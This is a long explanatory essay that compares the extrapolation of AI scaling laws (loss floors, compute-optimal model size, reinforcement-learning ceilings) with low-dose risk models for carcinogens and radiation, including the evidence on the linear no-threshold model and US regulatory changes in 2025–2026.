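The epidemiologists favoured the equation with two straight pieces. It fitted well, and because it is straight at low exposures, a regulator who extrapolates from it gets the same slope from any starting point in that range. This is a good practical reason to use the equation, but it isn't evidence that the true curve is straight at low exposures.

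### Two scaling curves that nearly coincide

AI developers have fewer rival equations to choose from, since most use a power law with a floor. Within that one equation, though, different floors can fit the same runs almost equally well. Let x be compute as a multiple of the smallest run, and take two curves:

high-floor curve: L = 1.7 + 1.3·x^(−0.15)

low-floor curve: L = 1.6 + 1.4·x^(−0.129)

| Compute (x) | High-floor loss | Low-floor loss |
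|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 3.000 |
| 10 | 2.620 | 2.640 |
| 100 | 2.352 | 2.373 |
| 1,000 | 2.161 | 2.174 |
| 10,000 | 2.027 | 2.027 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.864 | 1.836 |
| 100,000,000 | 1.782 | 1.730 |

Over an observed range of 1 to 10,000, the curves differ by at most about 0.02 nats. Chance differences between runs are about as large, so a single run at each scale could not show which curve is right. This is formally parameter uncertainty, because both curves have the same form. Enough repeated runs would distinguish them, but only if the true curve deviates from a power law by much less than 0.02 nats, and nobody has established that for language models in general.

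The floor and the exponent are hard to estimate separately because a change in one can largely compensate for a change in the other. In a power law with a floor, each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by a fixed fraction, 10^(−α), of the previous reduction. This fraction is 0.71 for the high-floor curve and 0.74 for the low-floor curve. Over the observed range, the successive reductions are 0.380, 0.269, 0.190 and 0.135 nats for the high-floor curve and 0.360, 0.267, 0.199 and 0.148 nats for the low-floor curve.

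The remaining reductions in loss form a geometric series. If the latest reduction is g and each is a fraction r of the one before, the rest add up to g·r/(1 − r), which is 0.33 nats for the high-floor curve and 0.43 for the low-floor curve. The estimated floor therefore depends heavily on r, which researchers have to infer from how the differences between noisy losses change. A slightly higher r means a lower exponent, more improvement still to come and a lower floor.

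At 100 million times the compute of the smallest run, the two curves still differ by only 0.05 nats. They disagree far more about how much compute it takes to reach a given loss:

| Target loss | Compute, high-floor curve | Compute, low-floor curve | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 18,000 | 16,500 | 1.1 |
| 1.85 | 1.8 million | 630,000 | 2.8 |
| 1.75 | 2.7 billion | 33 million | about 80 |
| 1.70 | never | 770 million | none |

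Zhao and Ren give the compute needed for an excess loss of ε as (A/ε)^(1/α). With an exponent of 0.15, 1/α is 6.7, so a 10% error in ε changes the compute by a factor of nearly two. Since ε is the target loss minus the estimated floor, a small error in the floor causes a large percentage error in ε when the target is close to it. If the floor of the high-floor curve were 1.71 instead of 1.70, every predicted loss would rise by 0.01, but the compute needed to reach 1.75 would be 4.4 times higher. *The Direct Approach*, which estimates the compute for a very small excess loss, depends on this calculation.

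Toxicologists also find a virtually safe dose by reading a curve backwards, from a chosen effect to the input that produces it. But converting risk to dose does not enlarge percentage errors when the exponent near zero dose is 1 or more, as it usually is in toxicology. The square-root equation for ethylene oxide is an exception. Its exponent is 0.5, so doubling the target risk quadruples the dose.

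Using a dose-response curve to predict the effect of a given dose is not safe either. In the National Academies' *Problems of Risk Estimation*, a committee fitted two S-shaped equations to the shrinkage of the thymus, an immune organ, in rats given the dioxin TCDD. At a daily dose of 0.0001 micrograms per kilogram, one equation predicted 0.0004% shrinkage in male rats and the other predicted 0.02%, a fifty-fold difference, though both effects are negligible. With few animals, even a single equation can leave the risk very uncertain. When the committee fitted a logistic equation to data on brain lesions caused by the disinfectant hexachlorophene, the 95% interval for the risk at an officially acceptable dose ran from 3 in 100 million to nearly 1 in 10.

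### How large a model should be

Scaling researchers have disagreed in this way about how large a model to train with a given amount of compute, C. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that it grows as about C^0.50, and Besiroglu and colleagues' later correction of Hoffmann's fit left this exponent almost unchanged. At 10^19 FLOP, the two laws give nearly the same model size, a little under 300 million parameters. At Gopher's compute budget of 5.76×10^23 FLOP, Kaplan's law gives about 800 billion parameters and Hoffmann's about 70 billion.

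For a millionfold increase in compute, Kaplan's exponent implies a model 24,000 times larger trained on only about 40 times more text, while Hoffmann's implies a 1,000-fold increase in both. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their law by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with about as much compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher used. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on most tasks.

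Kaplan and colleagues worked out that their own laws could not all hold indefinitely. If a developer follows their advice on model size, training text grows only as C^0.27, where C is compute. Their data law has loss falling as D^(−0.095), where D is the amount of training text, so loss can fall no faster than about C^(−0.026). Their compute law has loss falling as C^(−0.050), so it must eventually predict a lower loss than the data law allows. They estimated that the two laws cross at about 9×10^23 FLOP, with a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats, and warned that these figures could be off by a factor of ten either way. They concluded that the laws must break down at or before this point, and speculated that the loss there might be close to the entropy of language. GPT-3, which OpenAI described a few months later, used about a third of that compute.

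Later researchers traced most of the gap between the exponents to experimental design. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced Kaplan's result on two datasets, then corrected one design choice at a time. Three choices mattered. Kaplan's team had left out the computation in the model's last layer, used too long a warm-up (the initial phase in which the learning rate, or size of the training updates, rises), and not tuned the optimiser separately for each model size. With all three corrected, the result agreed closely with Hoffmann's. Careful decay of the learning rate was not essential to this agreement, although Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected that the learning-rate schedule explained the gap.

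The warm-up lasted 3,000 steps of about half a million tokens each, or 1.6 billion tokens. Hoffmann's results imply that a model should see about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with fewer than 80 million parameters should have finished training before the warm-up ended. Short runs therefore performed worse than they should have. At small budgets, this made training an even smaller model for longer look better, so the best model size appeared to grow faster with budget than it actually does.

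Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute much of the gap to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. The count left out the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a model with 4 layers and a width of 128 has 6.4 million parameters in this table and 0.8 million elsewhere. A model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 has 80 million in the table and about 1.5 billion elsewhere.

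A short calculation shows how this can produce an exponent close to Kaplan's. If depth grows in proportion to width, the number of parameters outside the table, N, grows as the cube of the width, while the table grows only in proportion to the width. The table dominates in very small models, so their total number of parameters is proportional to N^(1/3). If the training text, D, grows in proportion to that total, as under Hoffmann's rule, then D is also proportional to N^(1/3). Compute counted without the table, C, is proportional to N·D, or N^(4/3), so N is proportional to C^(3/4). The apparent exponent is therefore 0.75, even though the total number of parameters grows only as the square root of compute counted with the table. As models get larger, the table becomes negligible and the exponent falls towards 0.50.

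These distortions were largest in the smallest models and faded as the models grew, which tilted the fitted line. A distortion that changes smoothly with scale can leave the points on a line with the wrong slope, whereas random noise would have scattered them around the line. Repeating every run would not have exposed the problem. Epidemiologists worry about similar distortions in studies like the one on ethylene oxide, where the levelling-off at high exposures could be due to poor measurement of the highest exposures or to workers leaving early because they fell ill.

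### A ceiling that the early data do not determine

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for correct answers. Progress here has a ceiling where pretraining loss has a floor. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, present a training recipe named ScaleRL and describe the share of problems solved with an S-shaped curve:

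R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, R_max is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Pharmacologists call this the Hill equation. The physiologist Archibald Hill introduced it in 1910 to describe how oxygen binds to haemoglobin, and it is now a standard dose-response curve for drugs. In its usual form, dose replaces compute and C_mid becomes the EC50, the dose that gives half the maximum effect. With a starting value of 0 and a ceiling of 1, it is the logistic equation from the dieldrin example.

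Far below the midpoint, the equation reduces to

R(C) ≈ R₀ + (R_max − R₀)·(C/C_mid)^B

Here the ceiling and the midpoint appear only in the combination (R_max − R₀)/C_mid^B. A high ceiling with a distant midpoint can give the same curve as a low ceiling with a near midpoint, so we can't tell them apart from early data. Pharmacologists have the same problem when the highest dose they can give is too low for the effect to level off.

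Suppose a model starts at a pass rate of 20%, and two curves describe how that rate rises with compute. The first has a ceiling of 60%, a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours and a steepness of 1. The second has a ceiling of 100%, a midpoint of 27,700 GPU-hours and a steepness of 0.917. Between 100 and 3,000 GPU-hours, as the pass rate climbs to 29%, the curves differ by less than 0.1 percentage points. At 10,000 GPU-hours the first gives 40% and the second 43%, and at 100,000 they give 56% and 81%.

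Khatri and colleagues extrapolated much less far relative to their data, by a factor of only two. They fitted their equation to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, by which point the curve had already bent, and accurately predicted the rest of the run, up to 100,000. They also found that some methods that do better with little compute have lower ceilings and fall behind with more. A developer who wants to choose between recipes by their ceilings therefore has to keep training until both curves have started to level off, which takes a lot of compute.

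## The linear no-threshold default

Most radiation regulators use the linear no-threshold model (LNT) by default, which assumes that added cancer risk is proportional to dose, all the way down to zero. If 1,000 millisieverts (mSv) adds five percentage points to a person's lifetime risk of fatal cancer, then 10 mSv adds 0.05 points and 1 mSv adds 0.005. Natural sources give the average person about 2.4 mSv a year.

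The case for LNT combines an argument about cells with studies of exposed people.

### The argument from single tracks

Physicists use grays (Gy) to measure the energy that radiation deposits in tissue. For X-rays and gamma rays, one milligray (mGy) corresponds to 1 mSv. These rays knock electrons loose, and each electron leaves a short track of damaged molecules. A track either crosses a cell's nucleus or misses it, which limits how thinly a dose can spread across cells.

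At 1 mGy, each nucleus receives about one track on average. Because tracks fall at random, the share of nuclei hit at a dose of d mGy is 1 − exp(−d), which is 9.5% at 0.1 mGy and 1% at 0.01 mGy. In this range, cutting the dose tenfold reduces the number of nuclei hit about tenfold but barely changes the damage in each one that is hit.

The argument for LNT needs four premises:

- A single track can damage DNA.
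- The number of tracks is proportional to dose.
- Cells do not repair all of the damage correctly.
- One altered cell can start a cancer.

Critics of the premise about damage point out that ordinary metabolism damages each cell's DNA tens of thousands of times a day, whereas a dose of 1 mGy breaks both strands in only about one cell in 25. Defenders reply that metabolism mostly damages one strand at a time, so the cell can copy the missing information from the other strand. A radiation track often does several kinds of damage within a few nanometres, which cells repair less reliably.

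Almost everyone accepts that the number of tracks is proportional to dose, but researchers disagree about whether cells respond to each track independently. In laboratory experiments, irradiated cells send signals that can harm neighbouring cells or make them more resistant, so the harm isn't necessarily proportional to the number of tracks. Nobody has shown how much this signalling changes cancer rates in people, or in which direction.

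Repair is the most contested premise. In 2003, Kai Rothkamm and Markus Löbrich gave human cells about 1 mGy of X-rays and found that double-strand breaks persisted for days while the cells were not dividing. Once the cells divided, the number of breaks fell to the level in unirradiated cultures, apparently because the damaged cells had died. Critics of LNT take this as a sign that tissue can lose a few damaged cells without harm, which avoids the risk of a faulty repair. Defenders answer that the clean-up would have to be perfect to create a threshold. If cells deal correctly with 99% of the damage at every low dose, the risk is a hundredth of what it would otherwise be but still proportional to dose. In *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) quotes a 2012 staff paper to the same effect, that a threshold requires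 either totally effective repair or single tracks that cannot do harm.

As for the last premise, most tumours do descend from one cell, but that cell usually needs several mutations and has to escape the body's defences. According to the staff paper, these defences can fail, and there is no reason to think they work differently against tumours caused by radiation.

Even if all four premises are true, they support only part of LNT. If risk at dose d is a·d + b·d², where the squared term comes from pairs of tracks that combine to do damage neither would do alone, all four premises hold and there is no threshold. But a straight line drawn from high-dose data down to zero then overstates the risk at low doses, where only the first term matters. At 100 mGy, near the bottom of the range where studies of people are informative, each nucleus receives about 100 tracks. The premises are good grounds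 for thinking that risk is proportional to dose below about 1 mGy, but they don't establish that the slope there is the same as above 100 mGy.

### The atomic-bomb survivors

The most important human evidence comes from the Life Span Study of people who survived the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. *Eight decades of research on the long-term health effects of radiation* (Kamiya, Sakata and Rajaraman, 2025) reports that the study has 120,321 members, including residents who were outside the cities when the bombs fell. Researchers estimated each survivor's dose from their location, their posture and whatever shielded them from the explosion. They have lost track of only 0.07% of the members. About 80% of members had doses below 100 mGy, and only 2% had 1 Gy or more.

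In 2017, Eric Grant and colleagues analysed cancers diagnosed between 1958 and 2009. They counted 22,538 solid cancers, meaning all cancers except those of the blood and lymph, and attributed 992 to radiation. In women, the excess relative risk, which is the proportional increase over the cancer rate without exposure, rose linearly by 0.64 per Gy, so a dose of 1 Gy raised the cancer rate by 64%.

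In men the curve bent upwards. The excess relative risk was 0.20 at 1 Gy and 0.010 at 0.1 Gy, half what a straight line from zero to the 1 Gy estimate would give. The 95% interval at 0.1 Gy just included zero. Grant and colleagues could not explain why men and women differed, and wrote that uncertainty about the shape ruled out firm conclusions for radiation protection. According to Kamiya and colleagues, later analyses suggest that the curvature is not limited to either sex. It may come from combining cancers of organs that respond differently to radiation.

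International standards do not yet reflect this. *The importance of data from the atomic bomb survivors* (2025) explains that the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) based its 2007 risk estimates for solid cancer on diagnoses up to 1998 and on models linear in dose.

Opponents of LNT dispute that the survivors' data show a linear response. *A message to Fukushima* (2016) argues that the response turns down at high doses, bends at middle doses, and shows no significant harm at low ones. The downturn is weak evidence about low doses, because very high doses kill cells that might otherwise have become cancerous. The bend is a fair objection to a single slope. The lack of significant harm at low doses is compatible with both views. An analysis of deaths up to 2003 put the most likely threshold at zero, but its 95% upper limit was 150 mGy, more than most survivors received.

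Grant and colleagues fitted a straight line to both sexes together and found a significant trend among people with doses of 0 to 100 mGy. This shows that risk rises somewhere in that range, but a curve that stays flat up to 20 or 30 mGy could produce a similar trend. The ICRP considers the evidence uninformative at a few tens of millisieverts and below, because small biases and chance variation in the cancer rate hide any effect.

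### Nuclear workers

The survivors received their doses within seconds, whereas most people regulators protect receive theirs over years. The International Nuclear Workers Study (INWORKS) covers people who wore dosimeters at work in France, the United Kingdom and the United States. Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues published its largest update in 2023, with 309,932 workers and 28,089 deaths from solid cancers. The death rate from these cancers rose by 52% per Gy, with a 90% confidence interval of 27% to 77%.

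Richardson and colleagues then restricted the analysis to cumulative doses below 100 mGy. The estimate roughly doubled, from 52% per Gy over the full range to 112% per Gy, with an interval of 45% to 180%. The interval excludes zero, which is direct evidence of harm below 100 mGy. But it also includes 52%, so the result does not establish that the curve is steeper at these doses. When they kept only doses below 20 mGy, the interval included zero.

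The main worry is confounding, which occurs when another cause of cancer varies with dose. At 52% per Gy, a worker with 20 mGy has a cancer death rate only about 1% higher than an unexposed worker. A slight difference in smoking could produce that increase, and INWORKS has no individual smoking records. Richardson and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without lung cancer and cancer of the lining around the lungs, which smoking and asbestos affect most. The estimate changed only modestly, which makes smoking a less likely explanation, although it causes other cancers too.

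*Risk of cancer associated with low-dose radiation exposure* (Leuraud, Richardson and colleagues, 2021) compared an earlier version of the worker data with data on bomb survivors who were exposed at working age. The excess relative risks were almost the same, 0.29 per Sv for the workers and 0.28 for the survivors, and neither group showed much evidence of a curved dose response. Two populations with such different exposures are very unlikely to share the same biases, so this agreement is some of the best evidence for a roughly linear response down to about 100 mGy.

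### Radon in homes

Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. Its decay products lodge in the lungs and emit alpha particles, whose tracks do far more damage than those of electrons. In 1995, the physicist Bernard Cohen tested LNT by comparing average radon levels with lung cancer death rates in 1,601 US counties, home to about 90% of the population. Counties with more radon had less lung cancer, and the slope was about 20 standard errors away from the LNT prediction. Adjusting for smoking and for 54 socioeconomic variables, one at a time, did not remove the discrepancy.

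Cohen had a clever reason for using averages. If risk is proportional to dose, a county's added cancers depend only on its average dose, however unevenly the dose is spread among residents. For radon, though, this reasoning fails because radon multiplies the risk that a person already has from smoking. Let b be a person's lung cancer risk without radon, r the radon level at home, and β the proportional increase in risk per unit of radon. Averaging b·(1 + βr) over a county gives

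county rate = b̄·(1 + β·r̄) + β·cov(b, r)

where b̄ and r̄ are county averages. The covariance, cov(b, r), is negative if smokers tend to live in houses with less radon, and nobody can calculate it from county averages. Errors in b̄ are an even bigger problem, since smokers have about 25 times the lung cancer risk of people who have never smoked.

The result can reverse. Suppose, for example, the lung cancer risk without radon is 10% for smokers and 0.4% for everyone else, and every 100 becquerels per cubic metre (Bq/m³) of radon raises both risks by 16%.

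| | Low-radon county | High-radon county |
|---|---|---|
| Radon level | 50 Bq/m³ | 150 Bq/m³ |
| Share of residents who smoke | 50% | 40% |
| Risk for a smoker | 10.8% | 12.4% |
| Risk for a non-smoker | 0.43% | 0.50% |
| Risk for the whole county | 5.6% | 5.3% |

Smokers and non-smokers are both worse off in the high-radon county, yet its overall rate is lower. Drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages in this way is called the ecological fallacy. A gap in smoking of only 7 percentage points would be enough to hide the effect of radon here, so the adjustment for smoking has to be very accurate. Jerome Puskin of the US Environmental Protection Agency showed in 2003 that the adjustment probably was not accurate enough. Other cancers caused by smoking, on which radon has little or no known effect, were also rarer in counties with more radon, but cancers unrelated to smoking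 showed no such pattern.

Case-control studies avoid the problem by collecting data on individuals. Researchers find people with lung cancer and similar people without it, measure radon in their current and past homes, and ask them about smoking. In 2005, Sarah Darby and colleagues pooled 13 European studies with 7,148 patients and 14,208 controls. Lung cancer risk rose by 8.4% per 100 Bq/m³, or 16% after a correction for errors in measuring long-term radon exposure. The relation looked linear, and it remained significant when they used only homes below 200 Bq/m³. A pooled analysis of seven North American studies, published the same year, found an increase of 11%, with a confidence interval that extended down to zero.

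A smaller case from Japan follows the same pattern. *Overview of Biological, Epidemiological, and Clinical Evidence of Radiation Hormesis* (2018), a review sympathetic to the idea that low doses are beneficial, describes a report of unusually low cancer mortality in Misasa, a spa town known for its radon. Six years after that report, researchers grouped the town's residents by the radon levels in their homes and found no difference in cancer mortality between the groups.

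The studies of individuals are much better evidence than Cohen's, and they are evidence against a threshold at the radon levels found in ordinary homes. They are weaker evidence about X-rays and gamma rays, because a single alpha particle gives a nucleus a dose hundreds of times larger than a single electron track does.

### A true model or a prudent rule

Expert committees have disagreed about LNT after reviewing much the same evidence. In 2005, the French Academy of Sciences and National Academy of Medicine questioned its use below 100 mSv, and especially below 10 mSv. They argued that cells defend themselves differently at low doses, so risk per unit of dose should not be constant. A year later, a committee of the US National Research Council concluded in BEIR VII, its seventh report on the biological effects of radiation, that the evidence was consistent with LNT. The committee estimated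 that 100 mSv would cause cancer in about one person in 100, while 42 would develop it from other causes.

In 2018, the US National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements (NCRP) reviewed 29 studies of exposed populations in its Commentary 27. It judged that five gave LNT strong support, 15 gave it weak to moderate support, and nine gave no support or were inconclusive. The NCRP recommended keeping the model because no alternative seemed more practical or prudent for radiation protection.

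That recommendation is about a rule and does not require LNT to be true. The French academies accepted that LNT could be a useful regulatory tool above 10 mSv, even though they doubted its biological basis. The two sides are therefore closer on policy than on science. In 1991, the NRC adopted the model "as a policy matter" while acknowledging that effects at very low doses were not firmly established. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* instead calls LNT "scientifically established", which is reasonable for doses around 100 mSv but goes too far for doses of 1 mSv.

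The difference matters when someone uses the model to count deaths. Suppose ten million people each receive 0.01 mSv. At a risk of 5% per sievert, LNT implies five deaths. Someone who thinks LNT is true should expect roughly that many, but someone who uses it only as a precaution is not making a forecast, and the true number could be zero. The ICRP advises against calculating deaths this way from tiny doses spread over large populations.

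A rule that probably overstates the risk can still be imprudent, because precautions can themselves do harm. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japanese authorities attributed more than 2,000 deaths in the prefecture to evacuation and other indirect effects of the disaster, while a United Nations scientific committee found no documented health effects from the radiation itself. LNT is also not the most cautious curve available. If the slope below 100 mGy is double the slope over the full range, as the central INWORKS estimates suggest, a straight line fitted to all the data would understate the risk at those doses.

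### US policy in 2025 and 2026

US law pairs dose limits with a requirement to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", known as ALARA. A nuclear plant must keep a worker's dose below 50 mSv a year and make reasonable efforts to reduce it further. Under LNT, every reduction in dose reduces risk, so there is always some benefit to weigh against the cost.

In 2015, opponents of LNT submitted three petitions asking the NRC to abandon it, arguing mainly that low doses are beneficial. The NRC rejected the petitions in 2021, citing a lack of compelling evidence. On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to reconsider both LNT and ALARA and to consider "determinate radiation limits", meaning fixed limits with no duty to reduce doses further. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that at an NRC meeting that July, some speakers called LNT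 inappropriate for low doses and others said that recent science supported it.

The Department of Energy, which has its own radiation rules, acted before the NRC. It announced the end of ALARA in an internal memo of 9 January 2026, although *Radiation Standard Shift Might Add Complications For Cos* (Campbell, Jochim and Noble, 2026) cites a report from later that month that ALARA was still the department's standard. *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the department had stopped using it by July.

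The NRC's own proposal, published on 15 July 2026, would remove ALARA from the regulations but keep a linear model, because the agency found "no consensus-supported, regulation-ready alternative". The agency rejected determinate limits for cancer for the same reason. It also cited a 2020 analysis concluding that any threshold would be no higher than 10 mSv, a fifth of the yearly limit for workers.

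The NRC proposes replacing ALARA with a graded approach, in which specific protective measures become compulsory as doses approach the limits. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the exposure standards for workers and the public "are not changing". The standard limits would stay the same, but the proposal adds exceptions. Workers could exceed some annual limits if their doses stayed within a multi-year limit, and operators could apply for higher public limits case by case.

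The NRC's objection to ALARA is mainly about cost. It argues that inspectors and operators came to treat any available reduction as compulsory, however small the benefit. AIP reports that the agency gave $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a cost threshold. A person-rem is 10 mSv to one person, or 0.1 mSv to each of 100 people. Using the same threshold for both cases makes sense only if risk is proportional to dose, so even this test depends on a linear model. The NRC expects the whole rule to save industry about $9.5 million a year. At $5,200 per person-rem, about 1,800 extra person-rem a year would cancel that saving.

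The executive order set an 18-month deadline, which Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) gives as 23 November 2026. Public comments on the radiation rule closed on 31 August. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), updated on 1 September, lists 17 February 2027 as the planned date for the final rule, nearly three months after the deadline.

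### The cautious direction for a scaling law

In neural scaling, the counterpart of LNT is extending a straight line on a logarithmic plot of excess loss against compute. Developers use it for similar reasons. The line fits their data and needs few constants, and no alternative has comparable support. It also has a better empirical record than LNT has at low doses, because later training runs have tested it two to four orders of magnitude beyond the data used to fit it.

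Overstating radiation risk makes operators, and eventually their customers, pay for unnecessary protection, while understating it exposes workers and neighbours to cancer. Regulators can reasonably prefer the first error, and this preference gives LNT much of its appeal. A similar default is harder to defend as a precaution in scaling forecasts, because some users fear overestimates and others fear underestimates.

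A safety planner worries about underestimating a model's capability, because safeguards have to be ready before the model can do serious harm. If they come too late, much of the harm may fall on people outside the company. An investor who pays for data centres worries about overestimating capability, because a disappointing model may not earn back its cost, and shareholders and lenders bear that loss first.

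The planner and the investor can need very different plans even when the curves are nearly identical, as with the two whose floors are 1.6 and 1.7 nats. The low-floor curve reaches a loss of 1.75 nats at 33 million times the compute of the smallest run, and the high-floor curve reaches it at 2.7 billion times. For simplicity, assume that a lower loss always means a more capable model. If a loss of 1.75 nats marks a dangerous ability, the planner should have safeguards ready at 33 million times. The investor should be able to pay for 2.7 billion times if that loss is instead the point where a product becomes profitable.

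A short calculation shows how cautious each of them should be. Let u be the cost of each unit by which capability exceeds the plan, and o the cost of each unit by which it falls short. Raising the planned level slightly saves u if capability turns out to be above it and costs o if capability turns out to be below it. The two balance when

chance that capability is below the plan = u / (u + o)

A safety planner for whom underestimating capability is nine times as bad as overestimating it should plan for the 90th percentile. An investor for whom overestimating is three times as bad should plan for the 25th. The median is right only for someone who loses equally from both errors. Some investors should also plan above the median, for instance those who fear losing a market to a rival more than having an idle data centre.

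An AI company has to plan both its finances and its safety work, often from the same scaling law. If it schedules safety work using a deliberately modest forecast from its financial plan, the safeguards are likely to be late.

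## Whether a theory of the mechanism justifies extrapolation

A regulator or developer who extends a straight line by default has no direct evidence of the curve's shape beyond the range of the data. An explanation of what produces the curve could provide some evidence. Toxicologists have looked for such explanations since the 1970s, and scaling researchers now have several competing ones.

### Adding to a process that already causes cancer

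Crump, Hoel and colleagues (1976), in *Fundamental Carcinogenic Processes and Their Implications for Low Dose Risk Assessment*, argued that risk is proportional to dose at low doses under almost any dose-response equation. Their argument starts from the background rate. Control animals get tumours too, so something is already causing cancer in them. Suppose a chemical speeds up that same process. The background then acts like a dose b that every animal receives, and a dose d of the chemical raises the total to b + d. If P is the tumour rate at a given total dose, then for small d

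P(b + d) = P(b) + P′(b)·d + ½P″(b)·d² + …

P′(b) is the slope of the curve at the background dose b. Cutting d tenfold shrinks the first added term tenfold and the next one a hundredfold, so at low enough doses only the first matters. This holds whatever shape the curve has at high doses.

For example, suppose the tumour rate rises as the cube of the total dose and is 10% at the background dose b. If d is the added dose in units of b, the rate is 0.1·(1 + d)³, and an added dose of 0.0000033 causes one extra tumour per million animals. If the chemical instead worked through a separate process with the same cubic curve, it would add 0.1·d³ to the rate, and one extra tumour per million would require a dose of 0.022, about 6,500 times higher.

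The assumption has a similar effect on the dieldrin experiment, where four equations gave virtually safe doses that differed by a factor of about 5,000. Those fits treated background tumours as independent of the dose. If the equations are refitted with b + d in place of d, and b is estimated from the data, all four give a virtually safe dose of about 0.00001 ppm. The new curves stay within about six percentage points of the observed rates, which is roughly the chance variation in a group of 60 mice. An assumption about mechanism therefore removes nearly all the disagreement between the equations, but the mouse data are too noisy to show whether it is true of dieldrin.

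The first of the argument's two premises is that the chemical and the background share a process. If they don't, b is zero, and whether risk is linear at low doses depends on the slope of the curve at zero dose, which is positive for the one-hit equation but not for Mantel and Bryan's. They don't have to share the whole process. In the models that Crump and colleagues examined, risk is linear at low doses unless every route from the chemical to cancer includes at least two events that happen only when the chemical is present.

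The second premise is that the slope at b is positive. It fails if cancer requires a total dose above some threshold and the background dose is below it. Crump and colleagues replied that cells, or people, are unlikely to all have the same threshold. If thresholds vary and some lie close to b, a small extra dose pushes a few cells or people over theirs, and the number pushed over is proportional to the extra dose.

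Their evidence for a shared process was indirect. Tumours in exposed animals usually look like those in unexposed ones. They acknowledged that this similarity is consistent with a common cause but doesn't prove it. They also excluded some agents from the argument, such as a change in diet that causes cancer by altering gut bacteria.

Even if both premises hold, a line drawn down from high-dose data can be too steep. Crump and colleagues calculated that, for multistage models, such a line can overstate the added risk at low doses by at most 44% if the tested dose doubles the background rate. The overstatement can reach a factor of 22 if the tested dose adds 100 times the background rate, as can happen with very rare tumours.

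### Modelling the biology directly

Other researchers tried to replace general arguments with a model of how tumours develop. The most common is two-stage clonal expansion. A normal cell first mutates into an "initiated" cell, which can divide and pass on the mutation. Initiated cells multiply if they divide faster than they die, and a second mutation turns one of them malignant. With N normal cells, mutation rates μ₁ and μ₂, and a gap g between the division and death rates of initiated cells, new malignant cells appear at age t at a rate of approximately

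μ₁·μ₂·N·(e^(g·t) − 1)/g

A chemical can raise either of the two mutation rates, or it can change g. Because g is in an exponent, small changes to it have large effects. If initiated cells divide at a rate of 1.00 a year and die at a rate of 0.90, raising the division rate by 1% increases the rate of new malignant cells at age 70 by 83%.

To use the model at low doses, a toxicologist has to know how the dose affects these rates. Kenny Crump, who led the 1976 work, later helped write a critical review of such models, *What Role for Biologically Based Dose–Response Models in Estimating Low-Dose Risk?* In it, Crump, Chen and colleagues (2010) pointed out that a small change in cell division is as hard to detect as a small change in tumours. Counting more cells per animal doesn't help much, because the animals themselves differ. Modellers therefore fit an equation to cell data from high doses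 and extrapolate it to low doses, which raises the same problem as extrapolating from tumour data.

When researchers modelled lung cancer from ceramic fibres, there were no data on how the fibres affected the first mutation, so they tried both a linear and a quadratic relation. The two versions fitted the rat tumour data similarly, but at one fibre per millilitre of air, the quadratic version gave about a hundredth of the risk that the linear version did.

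The data on formaldehyde were far better, and included 20 years of research on nasal cancer in rats, measurements of cell division and calculations of how much of the gas reaches different tissues. The modellers concluded that the risk to people at relevant exposures was at most one in a million, and described their estimates as conservative. Other researchers then made small changes to the assumed effect of dose on the division or death of initiated cells. The model still fitted the data, but its estimates of risk rose by several orders of magnitude. According to Crump and colleagues, no model of this kind had been widely accepted for estimating low-dose risk, though they considered such models useful for testing ideas about how a chemical causes cancer.

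The additivity argument is more robust than a two-stage model because it requires much less biological detail. It assumes a shared process and a positive slope, whereas a two-stage model requires an equation for each rate that the chemical affects.

A mathematical theorem can also fail to justify an extrapolation. Some toxicologists assume that people's tolerances to a chemical follow a log-normal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. One justification is the central limit theorem, under which the product of many independent factors tends towards this distribution. Crump, Chiu and Subramaniam (2009), in *Issues in Using Human Variability Distributions to Estimate Low-Dose Risk*, objected that nobody had shown that the relevant factors are independent or that they multiply. Even if both conditions hold, the approximation is worst in the tails, where low-dose risks lie. In one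 of their examples, with ten factors, the log-normal curve gave a risk of one in 100 million when the true risk was one in 100,000.

### Dividing up a data manifold

The additivity argument has no close counterpart in scaling. It works because low doses are close to a measured point, the control group. An expansion around the largest training run also gives a straight line on logarithmic axes, but only for slightly larger runs. A theory that justifies a longer extrapolation has to explain the whole curve.

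Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, proposed that a network learns to place its inputs on a surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the raw data. Let d be the number of dimensions. The exponent then follows in four steps:

1. The model divides the manifold into small cubes with sides of length h. This takes about h^(−d) cubes, so if each uses a fixed number of parameters, N is proportional to h^(−d).
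2. Within each cube, the model approximates the correct answer with a linear function. If the correct answer varies smoothly, the error is proportional to h².
3. The excess loss is proportional to the square of this error, or h⁴.
4. Since h is proportional to N^(−1/d), the excess loss is proportional to N^(−4/d).

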